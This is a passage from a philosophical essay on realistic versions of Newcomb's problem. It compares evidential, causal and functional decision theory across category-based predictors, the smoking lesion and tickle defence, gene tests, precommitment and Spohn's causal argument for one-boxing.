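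As Neal points out, she is right. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes and that Cassandra based her prediction on nothing else, so she can work out before choosing that the box is empty. EDT would also recommend two-boxing. Cassandra's 99% accuracy doesn't change this, because she could be right about nearly all philosophy students by predicting that they will all two-box.

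Viger and his co-authors argue that a person's psychological make-up is a common cause of her choice and the contents of the box. They compare the choice to the follow-through of a golf swing, which comes after the club hits the ball but is part of the same movement. The analogy doesn't fit their own story, though it may fit a predictor who studies a person closely. Cassandra learned only one fact about the student, and that fact would have been the same if the student had been a committed one-boxer.

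Neal suggests repairing the story by supposing that the student has only just started, has never heard what other philosophers think about the problem, and sees no reaction from her classmates. Her choice is then some evidence about what philosophy students do, and so about Cassandra's forecast, and EDT can recommend one-boxing again. But suppose she used to be a military intelligence officer and thinks this makes her unlike other philosophy students. Cassandra could be right about 99% of them and still have no skill at predicting someone like her.

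### How much private knowledge matters

Neal calculates how much such knowledge should change a chooser's estimate of the probability that the forecast is correct, when the predictor's accuracy is 0.7. He first supposes she knows which of two categories she is in, but not how its members tend to choose. She starts by treating every proportion of one-boxers as equally likely, rules out the combinations of proportions that would make an accuracy of 0.7 impossible, and counts her own choice as evidence about her category. If the categories are the same size, this probability stays at 0.7. If they contain 80% and 20% of people, it is 0.717 for a chooser in the larger category and 0.631 for one in the smaller.

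He then adds a trait that she knows about and the predictor doesn't, such as having developed a headache while deliberating. With two equal predictor categories, her estimate depends on how many people are like her in this respect:

| People who share her private trait | Probability that the forecast is correct | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.735 | $735,000 | $266,000 |
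| 60% | 0.725 | $725,000 | $276,000 |
| 50% | 0.700 | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| 40% | 0.662 | $662,000 | $339,000 |
| 20% | 0.562 | $562,000 | $439,000 |

The rarer the trait, the less she can infer from her choice about the people whose behaviour the predictor counted. On these assumptions, her estimate approaches 0.5 as the trait becomes unique to her, and EDT then recommends taking both boxes. But the assumptions are rather severe, because they treat the choices of people with and without the trait as initially unrelated. In other calculations, Neal assumes that each trait has a similar effect across categories and that she doesn't know how common the traits are. If she has no reason to think one category or trait more common than another, her estimate stays at 0.7. When he makes her expectations lopsided, it ranges from 0.641 to 0.736.

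Prior opinions about how people choose can have a larger effect. In Neal's most extreme case, the chooser is in a category with 20% of the population. Before learning the predictor's accuracy, she expects about 40% of that category and 28% of the other to one-box. She should then think the forecast is correct with probability 0.769 if she one-boxes but only 0.287 if she two-boxes. If she two-boxes, she should therefore expect to find the million. This can happen because a predictor trying to identify most of the one-boxers may have to forecast one-boxing for a small category even if most of its members two-box. In another of Neal's examples, all the one-boxers belong to a category containing 10% of people, and they make up 40% of it. The highest accuracy the predictor can achieve equally for one-boxers and two-boxers is 94.1%, which requires forecasting one-boxing for 94.1% of that category.

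Neal counts large departures from R as violations of the conditions for a Newcomb problem. That is a fair definition, but EDT recommends one-boxing in every case he tabulates. Even in the extreme case above, the expected value under EDT is $769,000 for one-boxing and $714,000 for two-boxing. Moderate private knowledge changes these values but not the recommendation, because EDT favors one-boxing even when the difference between a one-boxer's chance of the million and a two-boxer's is tiny.

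Someone who thinks she is nearly unique is in a different position. Neal imagines a participant who hits on a clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes, and doubts that a predictor who knows only her category could have anticipated it. Reuben Stern claims more generally that a chooser should regard her own choice as unpredictable, insofar as the norms of practical rationality apply to her. EDT would then tell her to two-box. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the 2018 collection, Gallow replies that this makes EDT's advice depend on whether she is predictable, while CDT's advice is the same either way.

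The predictor can make it harder for participants to think of themselves as exceptions by keeping its categories secret or making them so narrow that unusual traits are common within them. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) removes the chooser's private knowledge by giving the predictor all of the chooser's data and more. A predictor who works from a few categories knows much less about the chooser.

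### Whether this meets Bermúdez's challenge

According to Gallow, Bermúdez thinks that a realistic chooser can get all the readily available information about the forecast before deciding. She then learns nothing new about it from her act, and EDT and CDT recommend the same choice. The philosophy student fits this description very well, but a participant who doesn't know her category can't get the information she needs, because it is in the predictor's files. Neal describes the procedure in full and derives the required probabilities from it, which is most of what Bermúdez asked for.

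Neal's calculations show that a rational person could have these probabilities, given suitable ignorance, but not that real participants, with everything they know about themselves, would have them. He accepts that this is an empirical question, and says his argument needs only a case that is easy to imagine. Spencer reports a narrower version of Bermúdez's claim, that an *ideal* agent cannot face a Newcomb problem. Neal's participants are fallible, and he thinks they have to be, since perfectly rational people would all choose the same way. His construction therefore seems to meet the challenge for ordinary people, but it doesn't settle whether an ideal agent could face a Newcomb problem.

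The older claims still partly hold. Mackie was writing about a highly accurate predictor, and Neal agrees that near-perfect accuracy would require something more exotic than statistics. Ahmed's claim was about 90% accuracy, and in Neal's only worked example above that level, 90% of the population is in a category where nobody one-boxes. But EDT and CDT start to disagree at an accuracy so close to 0.5 that neither claim rules out a realistic test case.

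There may be an easier way to build one, because the chooser only has to *believe* that someone has predicted her choice. The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* gives an example in which an experimenter gives her a pill that blocks new memories for a few minutes. He then tells her that she faced the same choice yesterday, and that today's opaque box contains $1,000 for her favourite charity only if she left the visible $10 alone. The post suggests that many people who had watched this work on others would be more than 80% confident that he was telling the truth. Private knowledge is less of a problem here, since the prediction is based on her own choice a day earlier, when she had nearly all the same private traits, but the experimenter still has to make her believe in the pill.

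### One forecast for everyone

Neal also describes an impersonal version in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. The predictor estimates the proportion of one-boxers in a population, then fills every opaque box if most people one-box and leaves them all empty if most two-box. Participants know that the proportion of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

Take the adults of Toronto, with R = 0.8. A participant who has no other information starts out thinking that 80% and 20% are equally likely. If she regards herself as typical, her own choice is evidence about the majority. By Bayes' rule, on taking one box, her probability that most people one-box becomes

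(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If she takes both boxes, the same calculation gives 0.2. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, as it would with a personal predictor who is right 80% of the time. It recommends one-boxing unless she is already more than 99.97% sure what the majority chooses. CDT still recommends two-boxing.

The actual winnings look very different from EDT's expected values:

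| Population | Each one-boxer gets | Each two-boxer gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 20% one-box | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers leave $1,000 richer than one-boxers in both cases, so no one-boxer can ask her two-boxing neighbours why they aren't rich. The dialogue *Newcomb University* quotes Ahmed's claim that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us, but this is false within any one population in the impersonal version.

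An evidential theorist can revive the argument by pooling populations. If 100 participants come from a city where 80% one-box and 100 from a city where 20% do, the one-boxers get $800,000 on average and the two-boxers get $201,000. Spencer explains Ahmed's principled reason for comparing people in this way. Both sides agree that to compare winnings fairly, we should compare people who had the same opportunities. Ahmed counts something as an opportunity for a chooser if her confidence in it varies with what she intends to do. Nobody in either city knows which kind of city it is, so by this standard they all have the same opportunities.

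Spencer objects that deluding people would then be enough to improve their opportunities. Convincing poor people that hard work will make them rich would give them the opportunity to become rich, in Ahmed's sense, even if they never could. The objection seems especially strong in the impersonal version, where everyone in the two-boxing city faces an empty box. It is odd to say that they had the same opportunity as people whose boxes were full. The argument from riches therefore fails within a population, and it works across populations only if one accepts a standard of fair comparison that causal theorists reject.

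### Neal's argument for taking both boxes

Neal's argument about the category predictor runs as follows:

1. The chooser's act and the forecast are correlated only through common causes. Whatever shaped her thinking also shaped the people whose choices the predictor studied.
2. If she knew exactly what these causes were and how the predictor used them, she should take both boxes.
3. If an act would be right however the unknown facts turned out, it is also right while she doesn't know them.
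4. She should therefore take both boxes.

To illustrate the first premise, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and ancestry. A predictor there is right 80% of the time, perhaps because it has church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A woman reaching for both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty. She might guess that this has something to do with having read *The Divine Comedy*, or with conversations about predestination, but she can't tell which influence matters or in which direction. Neal argues that she doesn't need to know, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 on every hypothesis about how the correlation arose.

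The first premise is hard to deny, since Neal designed the predictor that way. An evidential theorist can also accept the second, because someone who knew all this would learn nothing more about the box from her choice. Ahmed rejects the third. Replying to a similar argument by John Pollock, he says that a chooser faces different problems before and after she learns such facts, because her act is a symptom of what is in the box only until she learns them. He says it begs the question against EDT to assume that this change is irrelevant unless her beliefs about causes also change.

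Ahmed seems right about this. Everyone has to restrict the third premise somehow, or it would support the student who reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether she passes or fails. Causal theorists restrict it to facts that the act doesn't influence, and evidential theorists to facts that the act is no evidence about. Neal needs the causal restriction, which is most of CDT. His argument shows what CDT implies in a realistic case, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who rejects that restriction.

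Ahmed's answer also has a drawback. An EDT chooser would pay to avoid learning her category, just as she would pay to keep the friend behind the box silent. In the two-category example, her expected value is $770,000 if she stays ignorant and about $312,000 if she is going to find out, so staying ignorant is worth up to about $458,000 to her. Ahmed can insist that these really are different problems, but that is a lot to pay to avoid learning a fact about, say, her brain volume.

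Neal thinks people one-box here because they can't picture so many possible causes at once, and fall back on the "quasi-magical thinking" that Shafir and Tversky described. If so, explaining the category predictor to people should make more of them take both boxes, though nobody seems to have tested this.

A further argument for two-boxing doesn't depend on the third premise. Resolving in advance to one-box usually looks worthwhile because the predictor might detect the resolution, but a category predictor can't. Someone who resolves today to be a one-boxer doesn't change her height or birthplace, so she has the same chance of a full box and gives up $1,000. The best policy to adopt in advance is therefore two-boxing, unless adopting a one-boxing policy would also change one of the facts the predictor uses. The money goes to people in the right category, so one-boxers can't argue here that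 it goes to anyone with the right way of choosing.

FDT also recommends two-boxing if the people the predictor studied decide by procedures unrelated to the chooser's. If enough of them share her procedure, its output affects the data, and FDT can recommend one-boxing instead. Suppose that in the impersonal version 40% of a city would one-box regardless, 40% would two-box regardless, and the remaining 20% all reason exactly as she does. Their shared procedure then determines which choice the majority makes, so FDT recommends one-boxing.

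## A predictor who detects a gene or an inclination

A category predictor combines many facts, most of which have little to do with why people choose as they do. Other predictors could rely on a single cause of the choice, such as a gene, a brain lesion, or the chooser's own first leaning towards one box or two. A single cause makes it easier to see why the forecast tends to match the choice. It may also let EDT agree with CDT, since a chooser can sometimes tell before she acts whether the cause is present.

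### The smoking lesion

The best-known case of this kind has no predictor. In it, smoking and lung cancer are strongly correlated, but only because a lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan knows this. She would enjoy smoking, and would prefer to smoke whether or not she is going to get cancer. Should she smoke?

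Suppose smoking has a utility of 1 for her and cancer has a utility of −100, and that 80% of smokers get cancer but only 20% of non-smokers do. A simple application of EDT gives smoking an expected utility of 1 − 80 = −79 and abstaining −20. It therefore recommends abstaining, although this would not lower her risk. CDT recommends smoking, which is better by one unit whether or not she has the lesion.

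Neal knows of nobody who thinks Susan should abstain. The argument from riches also has no force here. A healthy non-smoker might ask a dying smoker, "If you're so smart, why are you dying?" The smoker can reply that she had the lesion through no fault of her own. The non-smoker gave up a pleasure for nothing. The case therefore looks like a counterexample to EDT, and many evidential theorists have tried to show that EDT recommends smoking after all.

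### The tickle defence

Their usual argument starts from how the lesion gets people to smoke. Presumably it makes them want cigarettes, and Susan can notice a craving, or "tickle", before she decides. The argument has four steps:

1. The lesion leads people to smoke by giving them certain desires or beliefs.
2. Susan can tell whether she has those desires and beliefs before she decides.
3. Once she knows this, whether she smokes is no further evidence about the lesion. The craving screens off the act.
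4. EDT should therefore use the same probability of cancer for both acts, and it recommends smoking because she would enjoy it.

If Susan infers from her craving that she has a 70% chance of cancer, smoking is worth −69 and abstaining is worth −70, because refusing a cigarette won't change that chance.

Eells's argument for two-boxing under EDT works the same way, but without a bodily craving. He assumed that a common cause influences a rational person's choice by giving her beliefs and desires that make one act look best. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains that the relevant signal is a "metatickle", a proposition about the chooser's own beliefs and desires. If she knows these, she learns nothing more about the common cause from her act.

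Neal finds this perhaps too clever. He suspects that people say Susan should smoke because they can see that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that the tickle defence was added later to get the same answer without mentioning causes. He may well be right about people's intuitions, but the defence can still be correct about what EDT recommends. Ahmed points out that if Susan can sense the craving, the two theories agree about her case, so it can't help us decide between them.

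### A predictor who reads first inclinations

Imagine a scanner that detects which option a person first feels drawn to when she hears the rules. The predictor fills the opaque box if she is drawn to one box and leaves it empty if she is drawn to both. She then has plenty of time to think. Half of all people are first drawn to one box, and 90% of people end up following their first inclination. Out of 1,000 people:

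| First inclination | Opaque box | End up taking one box | End up taking both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box | $1,000,000 | 450 | 50 |
| Both boxes | Empty | 50 | 450 |

The predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, as in the standard example. What EDT recommends depends on whether the chooser has noticed her own inclination:

| What she knows | Chance of the million if she one-boxes | Chance if she two-boxes | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
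| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about her inclination | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| She was first drawn to one box | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She was first drawn to both | 0 | 0 | $0 | $1,000 |

EDT switches from one box to two whichever inclination she finds, even though the predictor's accuracy hasn't changed. A less reliable scanner wouldn't change this. If it misread 5% of inclinations at random, the 1s would become 0.95 and the 0s 0.05, but two-boxing would still be $1,000 better.

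However, EDT recommends two-boxing only if she is at least about 99.99% sure of her inclination. Suppose she is 99% sure that she was first drawn to one box. Only a tenth of people with that inclination take both boxes, compared with nine-tenths of the others, so two-boxing would reduce her confidence to about 91.7%. One-boxing would raise it to about 99.9%. EDT would still recommend one-boxing, because its expected payoff is about $81,000 higher.

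The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the tickle defence in which the chooser only needs to know the probability of the common cause. This seems too weak, because someone who knows that she has a 50% chance of each inclination still learns a great deal from her choice about which one she has. For the defence to work, she must be nearly certain about the cause, or about some belief or desire that fully screens it off from her choice, and few people know their own minds that well.

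Ahmed used the tickle defence to argue that Shafir and Tversky's experiment did not pose a genuine Newcomb problem. He speculated that the participants thought the program had identified whatever caused their initial inclinations. If they did, and knew those inclinations, EDT would have recommended taking both boxes. Neal accepts the inference but sees little reason to think the participants believed this about the program. The experimenters had told them that it analysed their preferences in earlier questions, which doesn't suggest that it relied on a particular feeling. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* also rejects Ahmed's view of these participants.

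A predictor who reads inclinations also gives people a reason to prepare. Someone who expects to meet one next month should train herself to feel drawn to one box, and then take both. If the training works, she gets $1,001,000. CDT recommends this too, since the inclination comes before the forecast and helps cause it. Training would not help against a predictor who reads a gene.

### Causes that act on the decision rule

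The tickle defence fails if the common cause affects how people decide without affecting anything they can notice beforehand. Nozick discussed a case in which it affects their decision rule, and Neal tells a story in which this happens with smoking. In it, everyone believes, without good reason, that smoking and cancer are correlated but that smoking doesn't cause cancer. Everyone wants to smoke but wants much more to avoid cancer. Some people smoke and others abstain. Researchers later find that the correlation is real, and a randomised trial confirms that smoking doesn't cause cancer. Interviews show no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. The remaining explanation is that a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that tells them to smoke.

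In this story everyone has the same craving, so Susan learns nothing about the lesion by noticing hers. Her decision is evidence about the lesion, though, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. The story works best if people don't know in advance which rule they will follow. Someone who has defended EDT in print for twenty years already has good evidence about whether she has the lesion, and her decision may add little.

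Eells and Ahmed both rejected the idea of a lesion that acts on the decision rule, but for different reasons. Eells thought that rational people with the same beliefs and desires would reach the same decision, so a common cause could not give them different decision rules. Neal replies that this assumes nobody has made a mistake about decision theory. People do make such mistakes, since philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades and cannot all be right. This reply seems decisive for real choosers. Susan may be trying her best to be rational, but she can't assume she has succeeded when so many careful people have failed.

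Ahmed's reason is that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking among people who had never heard of its link with cancer. Those people would make the same choice whether they followed EDT or CDT, so the lesion can't be making them smoke by converting them to CDT. Presumably it works through their desires instead. This is a good argument about the usual story, but it depends on some people not knowing about the correlation, and in Neal's story everyone knows. Neal admits that his story is implausible, though not much more so than the original.

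Ahmed accepts something very similar for the prisoner's dilemma. If two prisoners share only an inclination, each can notice her own and the tickle defence applies. But they might share a way of deliberating that involves chance. A prisoner who knows her beliefs, desires and passing inclinations would then still have to decide before she could know how her deliberation ends. Her decision is therefore new evidence about what the other prisoner will do, so EDT can recommend cooperating while CDT recommends defecting.

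Ahmed can consistently allow this for prisoners but not for smokers, although Neal finds it odd. Ahmed's objection was about smokers who don't know they face a dilemma, and both prisoners know they do. A gene that affected how people deliberate about Newcomb's problem would be more like the prisoners' shared way of thinking than like an ordinary lesion. The tickle defence would not apply to it, and EDT would recommend one-boxing.

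Neal thinks people should smoke even if the lesion affects their decision rule. He imagines us noticing that people we consider rational get cancer more often than other people. It would be strange to try to avoid cancer by doing something we consider irrational. An evidential theorist can answer that she doesn't consider abstaining irrational, but she still has to explain why Susan should smoke if the lesion affects Susan's desires and abstain if it affects her rule. The tickle defence gives a consistent explanation, but most people who say Susan should smoke probably haven't asked whether Susan can detect the lesion's influence. That supports Neal's suspicion that their intuition is causal.

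### Whether deliberation can remove the evidence

Richard Jeffrey offered a version of the tickle defence that doesn't depend on the chooser's initial inclinations. He argued that a person acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. By then she is almost certain what she will do, so she should learn almost nothing new about the forecast from her act, and EDT should favour taking both boxes.

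But she might be almost certain she will take one box. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled how her deliberation then unfolds, in an argument that Huttegger sets out in detail. In his model, p is the chooser's probability that she will end up taking both boxes. As she thinks, p rises if two-boxing currently has the higher expected value under EDT, and falls if one-boxing does. The gap between a one-boxer's and a two-boxer's chance of the million shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

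A simple formula with this property is

gap = 3.2 × p × (1 − p)

It gives a gap of 0.8 when she is undecided, the same as for a predictor who is 90% accurate. EDT favors one-boxing as long as the gap is larger than 0.001. So if she starts at p = 0.5, she becomes more confident that she will one-box until p falls to about 0.0003. Below that, EDT would favor two-boxing and p would rise again. She ends up 99.97% sure that she will one-box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Deliberation leads her to take both boxes only if she was more than 99.97% sure of doing so at the start.

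Eells replied that people also feel some urgency to decide, which pushes them out of this indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency is no part of EDT, so Eells had proposed a new theory. Huttegger instead changes how the evidence fades. In his model the gap shrinks as she deliberates, whether or not she is becoming certain of either act, and once it has gone it doesn't return. She may lean towards one box for a while, but eventually the gap becomes too small to outweigh the visible $1,000, and she settles on taking both.

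This shows that EDT and CDT can agree if deliberation brings out everything the act would reveal, but not that it always does. Huttegger accepts that the theories still conflict when a chooser expects not to be fully effective as an agent. Ahmed's prisoners also raise a problem for the model. If a prisoner can learn how her deliberation ends only by finishing it, the evidence may not fade gradually beforehand.

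### Paying to learn the gene

A chooser who can't detect the common cause by introspection might be able to take a test for it. Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argued that asking how the predictor works leads to a form of causal decision theory. In an example of his that Neal discusses, the predictor reads a gene, then fills the opaque box for people with the "one-box" variant and leaves it empty for people with the "two-box" variant. The chooser can take a genetic test before she decides, which is free in one version and costs $500 in another. Neal adds that such offers must be rare and come after the forecast, or the test would disrupt the statistics behind the predictions.

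Pollock argues that she should take both boxes whichever variant she learns she has, so she should take both now and keep her $500. CDT gives the same recommendation, as does FDT provided her variant doesn't depend on her decision procedure's output.

EDT also recommends two-boxing after the test. If the test finds the one-box variant, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If it finds the two-box variant, two-boxing is worth $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. Now suppose that the variants are equally common, that 90% of one-boxers have the one-box variant and that 90% of two-boxers have the two-box variant. Before the test, EDT values one-boxing without the test at $900,000 and two-boxing without it at $101,000.

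The value of buying the test depends on what buying it indicates about her gene. Let b be the probability that she has the one-box variant given that she buys. She will take both boxes whatever the result, so EDT values buying at

b × $1,000,000 + $1,000 − $500

| What buying the test indicates | b | EDT value of buying the test | EDT value of one-boxing without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about her gene | 0.5 | $500,500 | $900,000 |
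| Slightly less than one-boxing does | 0.8995 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| As much as one-boxing does | 0.9 | $900,500 | $900,000 |

If buying the test is no evidence about her gene, then under EDT she should not buy it. She should refuse even a free test and be willing to pay up to $399,000 to avoid one. EDT recommends buying only if b is greater than 0.8995.

Neal thinks that EDT would recommend paying a small sum for a lesion test when the lesion affects the decision rule, and then smoking whatever the result, which he calls clearly irrational. The formula for the gene test shows when something similar could happen. Followers of CDT never buy the test, because they would take both boxes anyway. If followers of EDT buy it, and they are the people who would otherwise have one-boxed, then buying is as good a sign of the one-box variant as one-boxing is, and EDT recommends buying. If followers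 of EDT don't buy it, the few buyers might have either variant, so b is about 0.5 and EDT recommends against buying. Whichever policy they follow, the resulting evidence supports it. Neal's criticism is fair for the policy of buying, since the buyer always ends up with $500 less than if she had taken both boxes without the test.

Pollock also claims that a rational, informed chooser who takes both boxes will receive $501,000 on average if the variants are equally common. This is the average of $1,001,000 and $1,000, so it assumes that half of rational two-boxers find the million. Pollock took the gene to influence people's intuitions only while they haven't fully worked out the problem. If so, as Neal points out, rational choosers don't face a Newcomb problem. Their choice is no evidence about the gene, so EDT also recommends two-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $501,000, compared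 with $500,000 for one-boxing.

Pollock later considered a property that predicts people's choices even when they deliberate rationally. He suggested that it might force them to take one box, in which case their choices would not be voluntary. Neal replies that if such a property makes choices involuntary, it does so whether or not a predictor uses it. Pollock's suggestion therefore raises the general question of free will and gives no special reason to take both boxes.

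If the gene does predict the choices of careful deliberators, Pollock and Ahmed can agree on every probability, and on what the chooser should do once she has seen the result. They disagree about whether an act that is better given each variant of the gene is also better when she doesn't know which variant she has. Neal's argument about categories also depends on this premise. Pollock relies on it because her act doesn't influence the gene, while Ahmed rejects it because her act is evidence about the gene until she sees the result.

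## A predictor who studies your reasoning without running a copy of you

Pollock's predictor reads a gene and learns nothing about how the chooser thinks. Another predictor could interview her for an hour, find out which arguments persuade her, and work out what they will lead her to choose. It could do this without running a copy of her, just as a chess coach can see that a pupil will fall for a trap without copying the pupil's brain.

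Two arguments for one-boxing against such a predictor don't rely on EDT. The first is that the chooser could have committed herself to one-boxing before the interview, which would have helped cause the predictor to fill the box. The second is that the forecast depends on how her reasoning comes out, even though nothing she does now causes it. Both arguments depend on where the predictor got its information.

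### Committing before the interview

Suppose a predictor who is 90% accurate will interview the chooser on Monday and fill the boxes on Friday. On Sunday, somebody offers her a contract that forces her to take one box. If she follows CDT, she should sign. Signing will help cause a forecast of one-boxing, which raises her expected payoff from $101,000 to $900,000, so the contract is worth $799,000 to her. On Tuesday she should refuse the same contract even if it is free, because it can no longer affect the forecast and would stop her from taking the visible $1,000.

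These figures assume that the interview detects a commitment as reliably as anything else. If committing raises the probability of a one-boxing forecast by g, then committing is worth g × $1,000,000 − $1,000. At R = 0.9, g is 0.8, but committing pays whenever g is above 0.001, so a follower of CDT should sign even if the interviewer predicts rather poorly.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, uses such commitments to answer Nozick's question to one-boxers about what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like the smoking lesion, where most people would choose the dominant act. In Yudkowsky's variant, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, against which the gum offers some protection. A follower of CDT would want to commit in advance to one-boxing, but she would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because that wouldn't change her genes.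 The cases therefore differ even by CDT's standards, although CDT recommends the dominant act in both once it is time to choose.

EDT has a similar problem with a case that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Half the participants in a trial drink a soda that gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and half drink one that does the same for vanilla. Everyone who drank the first soda later receives $1 million, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. When it is time to choose, a participant who follows EDT therefore values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. But a binding promise made before the researchers assign the sodas is no evidence about which one she will get. She values a promise to eat vanilla at $501,000 and a promise to eat chocolate at $500,000, so she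 would commit to vanilla if she could, even though she would choose chocolate without a commitment.

Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla. Neither EDT nor CDT recommends taking one box and choosing vanilla, though four people are too few to show how common that combination is.

### An interview last week and a DNA sample at birth

Someone whom the predictor interviewed last week could have influenced the forecast by committing to one-boxing before the interview. But a predictor might instead use her DNA at birth, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in a note to *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* She could then never have influenced the forecast, so CDT recommends a policy of two-boxing from any point in her life. For this reason, the paper uses an evidential standard when it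 calls one-boxing the ex ante optimal policy. By that standard, the best policy is the one that goes with the highest expected payoff, whether or not adopting it would cause that payoff.

A chooser who never signed a contract can still ask what she would have wanted to sign. Cooper and colleagues cite David Gauthier (1989) and Christopher Meacham (2010) for the idea of judging an act by what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. By this standard, the chooser should one-box against the interviewer even if she first hears of the problem on Friday, because before Monday she would have wanted to commit to it.

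This removes the need for a contract, but it makes her choice depend on which earlier time she imagines. A causal theorist favours one-boxing if she imagines the day before the interview, and two-boxing if she imagines the day after. With the DNA predictor, she would have to imagine choosing a policy before her birth and suppose that the policy shaped her genes. It is hard to see why a standpoint she could never have occupied should determine what she does now.

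A causal theorist can instead maintain that the disposition to one-box may be rational even though the act is not. The philosopher William MacAskill takes a broader view of this kind in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), applying CDT separately to acts, dispositions and anything else one might evaluate.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, find this unsatisfactory because, by CDT's own standards, its followers should stop using it in future Newcomb problems but keep using it in any that are already under way. If a follower could change her habits of choice on Sunday, CDT would recommend one-boxing against predictors who gather their evidence after Sunday and two-boxing against those who already have it. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for a way of choosing that doesn't recommend its own replacement. Some causal theorists,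 including Joyce, accept this consequence. They can reply, as Yudkowsky had already acknowledged in 2010, that committing on Sunday and choosing on Friday have different effects, so it is consistent to want different things on the two days. This seems to answer the charge of inconsistency, though a two-boxer will still wish on Friday that she had been disposed to one-box on Monday.

### Spohn's causal argument for one-boxing

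In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that CDT itself recommends one-boxing. He had been a firm two-boxer since 1976, but he had come to hear self-pity in the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.

Spohn separates a decision from the act that carries it out. In Eells's version of the tickle defence, some unknown factor influences both the forecast and the decision. Spohn suggests that the decision could be the common cause, leading the predictor to forecast one-boxing and later leading the chooser to take one box. Deciding to one-box then brings about the million by ordinary causation, without any influence running backwards in time.

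Spohn thinks this is clearer in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether she drinks. At noon she will have no reason to drink, and if she foresees this, it seems she can't form the intention. Spohn replies that the scientist is asking her to decide before midnight, and that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. Someone who is decided in this sense gets the money and then drinks the toxin.

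He does not treat every common cause this way. In a case like the smoking lesion, he would still advise smoking. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke.

This is difficult to apply to Newcomb's problem because the chooser may first hear the rules when the boxes are already full. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberation reveals this to her. Similarly, most people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a different conclusion.

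Neal's objection seems right. If the chooser is still wavering in front of the boxes, the predictor had no settled decision to detect. If she then settles on one box, her decision comes too late to have caused the forecast. Spohn's argument supports deciding before the interview and sticking to the decision, which is much like signing the contract. The argument doesn't help someone who hasn't yet decided, and it fails against the DNA predictor, because her decisions couldn't have influenced her DNA.

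### Forecasts that depend on the decision procedure

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends one-boxing even to someone who had decided nothing beforehand. It adapts a version of CDT that represents a decision as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In that version, the chooser evaluates an act by supposing that she performs it and following the arrows forward, leaving everything else unchanged. Yudkowsky adds the abstract computation she is carrying out to the diagram, with arrows to her choice and to anything else that reflects the computation's result, including a forecast based on her reasoning. She then evaluates one-boxing by supposing that the computation results in one-boxing, so the forecast changes along with her act.

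FDT develops the same idea. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on what the sum is. They call the relation between each display and the sum "subjunctive dependence". If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green one instead. They think a good forecast of someone's reasoning depends on her decision procedure in the same way that the displays depend on the sum, although errors by the predictor weaken the dependence.

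Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, express this as a formula. Let F be the chooser's decision procedure. Write do(F = a) for the supposition that F returns the act a, with everything that depends on this result changed to match and everything else held fixed. The value of the act is

U(a) = sum over s of Pr(s | do(F = a)) × u(a, s)

where s ranges over the possible states, here the two forecasts, and u(a, s) is the utility of performing a in state s. CDT supposes only that the act is different, and EDT uses the ordinary probability of s given a.

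If the interviewer is 90% accurate because he works out what F will return, the chance of a full box would be 0.9 if F returned one-boxing and 0.1 if it returned two-boxing. FDT therefore values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, as EDT does. If the predictor uses only a gene, a different result from F would not change the gene, so the chance of a full box is the same for both acts. FDT then recommends two-boxing, as CDT does, because it is worth $1,000 more. Levinstein and Soares give a similar example in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT should take both boxes.

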